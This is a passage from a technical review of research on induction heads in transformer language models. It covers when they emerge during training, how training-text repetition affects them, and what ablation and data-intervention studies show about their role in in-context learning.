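| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |
| 128 | 8,192 | 360 | 374 million |

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlate at 0.986, and the estimated timing varied little across three random seeds. Model size was not a significant predictor. This fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that models of very different sizes change at about the same time, since those models had the same context size and, early in training, the same number of tokens per update.

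The correlation makes the equation look somewhat better than it is. The predicted and observed token counts both include the factor B × C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. Two quantities that share a factor this variable will correlate strongly even if the equation predicts the number of updates only moderately well. The correlation also appears to come from the runs used to fit the equation, so it doesn't test the equation on new runs.

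The last row of the table is a rough outside check on the equation. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch of about 128 sequences. The equation predicts emergence at 374 million tokens, but the phase change began at 1 billion or 2.5 billion, depending on which of the paper's dates is right. The prediction is roughly three to seven times too early.

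A context of 8,192 tokens is longer than any Aoyama and colleagues report using for training, and the slow learning-rate warmup in the 2022 models may have delayed the formation of their induction heads. The equation seems useful for comparing runs with similar settings, but not for estimating when the phase change occurs in an arbitrary model.

### What the training text has to contain

Batch and context size set the timing, but the text affects whether induction heads form and how strongly. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The architecture does not impose this limit, since Tom Lieberum, in his comment on the 2022 paper, reported that models easily learned induction from artificial sequences with a context of only four tokens. He suggested that the necessary length depends on how useful induction is for the data. Short stretches of natural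 text may contain too few repeated pairs.

Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training sequences that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens, while holding batch size and context size constant. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose faster and reached a higher level. No induction heads formed when the share was 30%.

They conclude that repetition does not affect when emergence occurs. However, the correlation between the two was −0.64 (p = 0.12) across only seven settings, so a moderate effect is still possible.

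They then separated two properties of repetition:

- **Frequency** is the share of positions at which the current token has already appeared earlier with a different token after it. At the second "Mrs" in a passage, for example, a model could look up what followed the first.
- **Reliability** is how often the same token then follows again. It is low if "Dursley", "Potter" and other names all follow "Mrs".

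The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text that used the word-pair statistics of real English, with a different combination of frequency and reliability for each model. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or more. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9.

A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 yields as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, because both products are 0.09. Only the first combination produced induction heads. In the second, the induction rule would be wrong nine times out of ten, like the prediction at "Mrs Potter", so learning it would do little to improve the model's predictions.

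The fitted boundary between success and failure is:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

At a frequency of 0.01, for example, reliability would need to be about 0.89. These models had a context of only 64 tokens, so the numbers may not apply to models with longer contexts.

A final experiment used fully artificial text to test other properties. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the added repetition, no model developed a high matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures showed partial signs of induction in some of these models, so whether induction heads had "emerged" depended on the measure.

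Uneven word frequencies, like those of natural language, and groups of tokens with similar successors made a difference only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the training text had both.

The measures also differ slightly in timing. Aoyama and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences always improved after the matching and copying scores. Accuracy counts only predictions in which the right token ranks first, so it doesn't change when that token rises from last place to second. A short delay between the heads' scores and a change in behaviour can therefore come from how behaviour is measured.

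Early emergence does not necessarily lead to a better model. With the total amount of training text held constant, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made emergence occur after fewer updates and lowered the final loss. Batch sizes above 64 raised the final loss again, probably because the model received fewer updates overall.

The experiments with repetition also suggest a test of the shared-cause explanation. A researcher could train a model on long texts with too few repeated pairs for induction heads to form, then measure its loss by position on ordinary text. If the loss still fell substantially between tokens 50 and 500, another mechanism would have to be causing the drop. Otherwise, induction would be the more likely explanation, although text with little repetition might also discourage other ways of using context.

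## Whether high-scoring heads cause in-context learning

Timing alone cannot rule out a shared cause for induction heads and in-context learning. Some researchers have therefore also removed high-scoring heads from trained models, while others have changed training so that induction heads form earlier, later or less strongly.

The results seem to conflict, largely because researchers use "in-context learning" for different outcomes. One is the fall in loss over the context, which the in-context learning score measures between tokens 50 and 500. Another is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a handful of examples. A third is verbatim recall, in which the model continues a list it has already seen.

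Copying is enough for verbatim recall, and it lowers the loss wherever ordinary text repeats. Some few-shot tasks require more than copying. For example, the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" doesn't contain the answer "Cairo", so no head can copy it from there.

### Falling loss

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, each removing a single head from one training snapshot. Their main results use a "pattern-preserving" method, which needs two runs on the same text:

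1. The first run uses the intact model and records every attention pattern.
2. The second run sets one head's output to zero and forces all the heads to reuse their recorded patterns.

Because the second run keeps attention patterns fixed, later heads attend to the same positions as before, and only the information they read there can change. This affects which head appears responsible for induction. A previous-token head contributes mainly by steering the induction head's attention, so removing it should do little harm under this method, whereas removing the induction head eliminates the output that depends on both heads. A full ablation lets later attention patterns change, so removing either head should disrupt induction.

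In attention-only models, every head acts linearly once the attention patterns are fixed, so removing a head subtracts all the terms that pass through it from the logits, apart from a final rescaling. The only path that avoids the heads depends on the current token alone. In-context learning is therefore nearly a sum of contributions from the heads. Olsson and colleagues found that, from the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of it.

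For most of the other heads, removing the head increased the measured in-context learning. The paper's explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. If removing a head makes the general predictions worse, the context can improve them more.

Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 nats at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, and removing a head raises these to 4.6 and 4.0. The in-context learning score, which is the later loss minus the earlier one, changes from −0.4 to −0.6. This counts as more in-context learning, although the model has become worse at both positions. An ablation study therefore needs to report both losses and the difference.

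MLP layers make the results harder to interpret because the heads' contributions no longer simply add up. Removing a head can shift the input to an MLP neuron so far that the neuron stops working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP may also use information from two heads but need only one of them, so removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

Olsson and colleagues call their ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in models with MLPs. In their six-layer MLP model, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite of the usual effect on the in-context learning score, and they list this result as unexplained.

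These ablations cover only the small models because removing every head in turn takes too much computation in larger ones. The computation grows roughly as model size to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large needs about 10,000 times as much.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed groups of heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads, which carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates. The difference was smaller in larger models.

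In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither group mattered noticeably more than random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results for small models, but the methods differ. Yin and Steinhardt replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros, and they left intact any heads that ranked near the top on the other score.

### Few-shot tasks with the answer in the prompt

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports some of the largest effects on few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova gave models labelled sequences and asked for the label of a new one. In the repetition task, for example, "X H X H" is labelled "Foo", and four random letters are labelled "Bar". In the word tasks, "grape shark" is "Foo" because it pairs a fruit with an animal, and "couch soldier" is "Bar" because it pairs furniture with a profession.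 With two labels and no examples, the intact models scored about 50%.

The researchers removed the top-scoring 1% or 3% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated text, and used random heads from the same layers as a control. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in per cent, with 20 examples in the four-label task and ten in the others.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Top 3% blocked |
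|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (ABAB) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Recursion (ABBB) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 | 58.9 |
| Centre-embedding (ABCBA) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 | 52.3 |
| Word categories, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| Word categories, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

Removing about ten heads nearly eliminated the benefit of the examples in two of the letter tasks. Accuracy on the two-label word task fell far only after the larger ablation. In that task, the model could not have found the label by matching words literally, because the researchers left out examples that shared a word with the query in the same role.

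The last column shows the results of the attention-knockout test, which leaves the heads in place but prevents them from attending to certain positions. In the word tasks, a token cannot attend to any token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category. In the letter tasks, the block covers only labels, line breaks and colons. Accuracy fell nearly as far as when the researchers removed the heads, except in the two-label word task.

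The test is less specific to induction than it appears. The model answers at a colon, and every earlier colon precedes a label, so the block hides all the labels from these heads, both right and wrong. A head that got information from the labels in some other way would also fail.

In InternLM2-20B, blocking heads usually hurt performance more than removing them. Removing the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task from 88.1% to 72.5%, while blocking them lowered it to 61.2%. This may be because a blocked head must still attend to some position and outputs information from it, whereas an average output is closer to neutral.

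Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring the benefit of examples as ten-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. For recognising subjective sentences, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama-3-8B reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For sentiment classification, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them.

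Hate-speech detection was the exception: removing the top heads had no more effect than removing random ones. When the researchers replaced meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar", removing the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy by about 20 points in the three tasks it could do, including hate-speech detection. In all these tasks, the answer is a label that already appears in the prompt.

### Function-vector heads

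Yin and Steinhardt attribute few-shot learning mainly to function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding it to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples. To find the heads that carry this information, the researchers score each head in three steps:

1. They run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and average the head's output over the prompts.
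2. They shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. They insert the average output while the model processes a shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Averaging removes most of the information about any particular answer, so a head with a high score must carry information about the task as a whole.

Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each score and found no overlap in seven of the 12 models and 5% to 15% in the others. Zero overlap is weak evidence in the smallest models, where 2% is only one to three heads. The two scores are related. In most models, the top function-vector heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads rank similarly for function vectors.

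Removing heads with high induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors, and the overlap grows as more heads are removed. To control for this overlap, the researchers repeated their ablations. When removing induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa.

They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Without the control, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With the control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

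The two kinds of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, but the difference widened in larger models. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much induction heads contribute to few-shot learning in large ones.

The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures how much a head affects few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and evaluation, so the result is not circular, but a score based on an effect should still predict similar effects better than one based on attention.

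Yin and Steinhardt's study does not show that Crosbie and Shutova were wrong about their own tasks, where the labels "Foo" and "Bar" are always in the prompt to copy. Yin and Steinhardt say that the correct answers in the tasks they used do not appear in the prompt. They suggest that some of the harm in earlier ablations came from removing heads with both functions. The attention-knockout results fit either explanation, so repeating the letter and word tasks with the overlap control would be a more direct test.

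Early in training, some heads have high induction scores that fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, induction heads could be important for developing few-shot learning even if a finished model hardly needs them for it.

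### Verbatim recall

In their 500-word recall test, Bajaj and colleagues measured the probability of the successor, the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. This outcome is much closer to the induction rule. The table shows the results for the base models after removing either the 100 heads with the highest induction scores or 100 random heads.

| Model | Intact | Top 100 removed | Random 100 removed |
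|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0093 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.0713 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |

Removing the highest-scoring heads almost eliminated successor recall in Gemma and greatly reduced it in Qwen. It also clearly reduced recall in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, where the successor probability was 0.043 with one high-scoring head removed and 0.014 with 100 removed. With 100 random heads removed, the probability was 0.069.

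The effect in Llama is weak because the full model gave the successor only a slightly higher probability than other words in the list, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. Removing random heads raised the successor's probability about ninefold, which suggests that the model could use the repetition but normally made little use of it.

Removing random heads had a similar effect in every model except the base version of Gemma. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads counteract successor recall. Olsson and colleagues also saw their measure improve after removing other heads, but that happened because the removal damaged general prediction. The same could be true here if removing random heads weakened other influences on which word the model predicts.

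Mean ablation gave similar but weaker results. In this study, it forces a head to spread its attention evenly, so the head still adds an average of what it reads. Removing heads only from the top or bottom half of the layers also had less effect than removing the same number from the whole model. The researchers infer that the induction heads that matter are spread through the model. However, a smaller effect is expected anyway, because this restriction leaves the strongest heads in the other half untouched.

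Llama's behaviour changed when the prompt made the task clear. In a second experiment, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to produce the copy of the tenth list. Letters recur across the lists, so a head that matches a single letter has many possible successors and needs more context to choose the right one.

The experiment measured how often the model followed a recalled letter with its correct successor. For the instruction-tuned Llama, this rate was 0.98 before any heads were removed. Removing the top 50 heads lowered it to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90.

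The control is less reliable for other numbers of heads. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing the top 25, with results of 0.46 and 0.54 respectively. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing 100 random heads reduced correct recall to zero. Results also varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of around 0.4 in many conditions. The experiment supports a role for high-scoring heads in both model families, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the number of heads removed.

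### Training without a reward for copying

Ablation shows what a trained model uses, but not what it needed to learn. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether few-shot learning can develop when copying does not help a model during training. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 40 billion tokens, one normally and the other, called Hapax, without the loss on any token that completed a repeated pair.

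If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice in the context, for example, the second "Dursley" does not count towards Hapax's loss, though it remains in the model's input. This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

The design removes the reward for correct copying but still penalizes the induction rule when it is wrong. For example, if "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier and is now followed by "Potter" for the first time, "Potter" still counts, and a head that promotes "Dursley" makes the prediction worse.

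Hapax's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Among extractive tasks, where the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt, 24 showed a statistically significant difference, and Hapax did worse on 23 of them.

Results were mixed on abstractive tasks, which require a new answer such as a capital city or a translation. Hapax did better on 13 of the 21 tasks that showed a significant difference. The table shows accuracy in per cent with five examples.

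| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Present tense to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Singular to plural | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| News category | 34.5 | 7.4 |
| Sentiment | 64.1 | 15.8 |
| Person to musical instrument | 23.7 | 1.4 |

Hapax did much worse on tasks where only a few answers are possible, so the right one often appears among the examples. When the examples did not contain the answer, Hapax did better on 24 of the 25 tasks where the difference was significant. These results fit the earlier ablations. Copying helps with labels that are already in the prompt, as in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, but the model can learn to produce new answers with much less copying.

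A stricter version of Hapax also ignored the loss on pairs that were similar to earlier ones. This excluded 52.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy on random repetition by 89%. The model did worse than the ordinary one on 18 of 24 abstractive tasks, though it did better on 16 of 29 when the examples excluded the answer. Having so much less training signal could explain some of the decline, so the stricter version does not show that abstractive tasks need copying.

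Measuring in-context learning by the drop in loss from token 50 to token 500 gave a different result. For Hapax, this drop shrank during training until loss was higher at token 500 than at token 50. Şahin and colleagues then kept only texts in which neither token completed a repeated pair. On these texts, Hapax had lower losses at both positions and a slightly larger drop between them, which developed gradually rather than in an abrupt phase change. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the usual score mainly measures gains from copying.

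However, the filtered comparison is biased towards Hapax. At the selected positions, the token that copying would suggest is always wrong, and Hapax learned in training not to favour it. Its lower loss may therefore come partly from avoiding wrong copies rather than from using the context better.

Hapax still developed some heads with high matching scores. Its top ten heads averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model, and one head scored close to 1. The researchers ablated the ten heads individually and found that six had been lowering the probability of the correct continuation, as the anti-copying heads in the 2022 study did.

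Another experiment suggests why the matching pattern persisted. The researchers took a layer's outputs from a partly trained model with previous-token heads and inserted them into a model with random weights. The random model's highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some untrained later heads therefore begin to match prefixes as soon as information about the previous token is available.

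### Changing the examples that build induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, left the training objective alone and changed the data. They estimated how much each training example contributes to a particular head, using an influence function:

influence of example z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the loss on the example, and f measures the head's behaviour. The gradients (∇) give how fast each changes with the head's weights, and H describes how the training loss curves around those weights. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers L(z), and the formula estimates whether this also strengthens the head.

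The researchers applied the method to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters while induction heads were forming. The most influential examples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless repeated strings. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the models after changing no more than 10% of the training examples. Ignoring the most influential examples delayed or weakened the induction heads, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating random examples had little effect. They also generated synthetic text from patterns in the influential examples. With this text, the induction score at the end of the test period was 0.485 instead of 0.432 in the 14-million-parameter model, and 0.558 instead of 0.508 in the largest model.

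The head scores eventually reached similar levels with and without the changes. In another test, induction scores still rose substantially when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training examples. The influential examples therefore help induction heads form faster, but ordinary text is enough for them to form.

In-context learning rose and fell with the induction scores. The researchers present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning, but they intervened on the data, which can affect more than the heads. Repetitive text could teach a model several ways to use context, and random examples do not control for this. The researchers accept that hidden factors may remain.

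They also measured how much loss falls, as the loss at token 500 minus the average over the first 50 tokens. On this measure, their results agree with Hapax that induction scores and gains from context rise and fall with how useful copying is in training. The disagreement is about few-shot learning, which Chen and colleagues did not measure. If the Hapax result holds more widely, removing repetitive examples should reduce the gain from context on ordinary text but leave the model's ability to name capitals mostly intact.

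Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested the opposite change. They added short copying exercises to the training of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first, an exercise preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models with and without the exercises were trained using the same amount of computation.

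The exercises increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. On 14 standard tests, the billion-parameter model averaged 24.2% after training on natural text alone and 24.3% with the best mixture of exercises. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word, it did best with natural text alone. Small models score close to chance on many standard tests, so those averages could hide a modest benefit. Still, the results show that higher induction activity does not always improve few-shot learning.

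### Heads with backups

Ablation can understate a head's importance if another head compensates for its removal. For example, removing either of two heads might lower accuracy by only 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 30. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem with single-head ablations. Removing heads both individually and in groups can reveal this compensation, because accuracy then falls by more for the group than the sum of the individual drops.

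Sabry and Belz found signs of such redundancy in their own models. They removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, presumably one per layer, since each layer has only 12 to 24 heads. This did more harm than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained on natural text alone. The copying exercises seem to have spread induction over more heads, so that each one mattered less. When models are compared by removing the same share of heads, a smaller drop could therefore reflect greater redundancy rather than less reliance on induction.

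The objection does not weaken results where removing heads considerably reduced performance, such as those for labelled patterns and serial recall. If backups compensated for the removed heads, the heads' true contribution would be larger than measured. The objection matters more for Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads from large models barely affects performance on few-shot tasks.

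Removing up to 20% of the heads together would also have removed most backups with high induction scores. However, the overlap control spares the top function-vector heads, many of which also have fairly high induction scores and could partly compensate for the removed heads. The experiment therefore shows that large models can perform the tasks without their other induction heads, not that those heads contribute nothing in the intact model. In the reverse test, accuracy fell sharply even though the top induction heads remained, so induction heads cannot replace function-vector heads.

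A similar limit applies to Hapax, which could develop another way of solving abstractive tasks over the whole of its training. Its success shows that few-shot learning can develop with much weaker copying, but an ordinary model may still use induction heads for the same tasks. An experiment that removed the strongest matching heads from both models and compared their loss of accuracy on abstractive tasks would help show whether it does.
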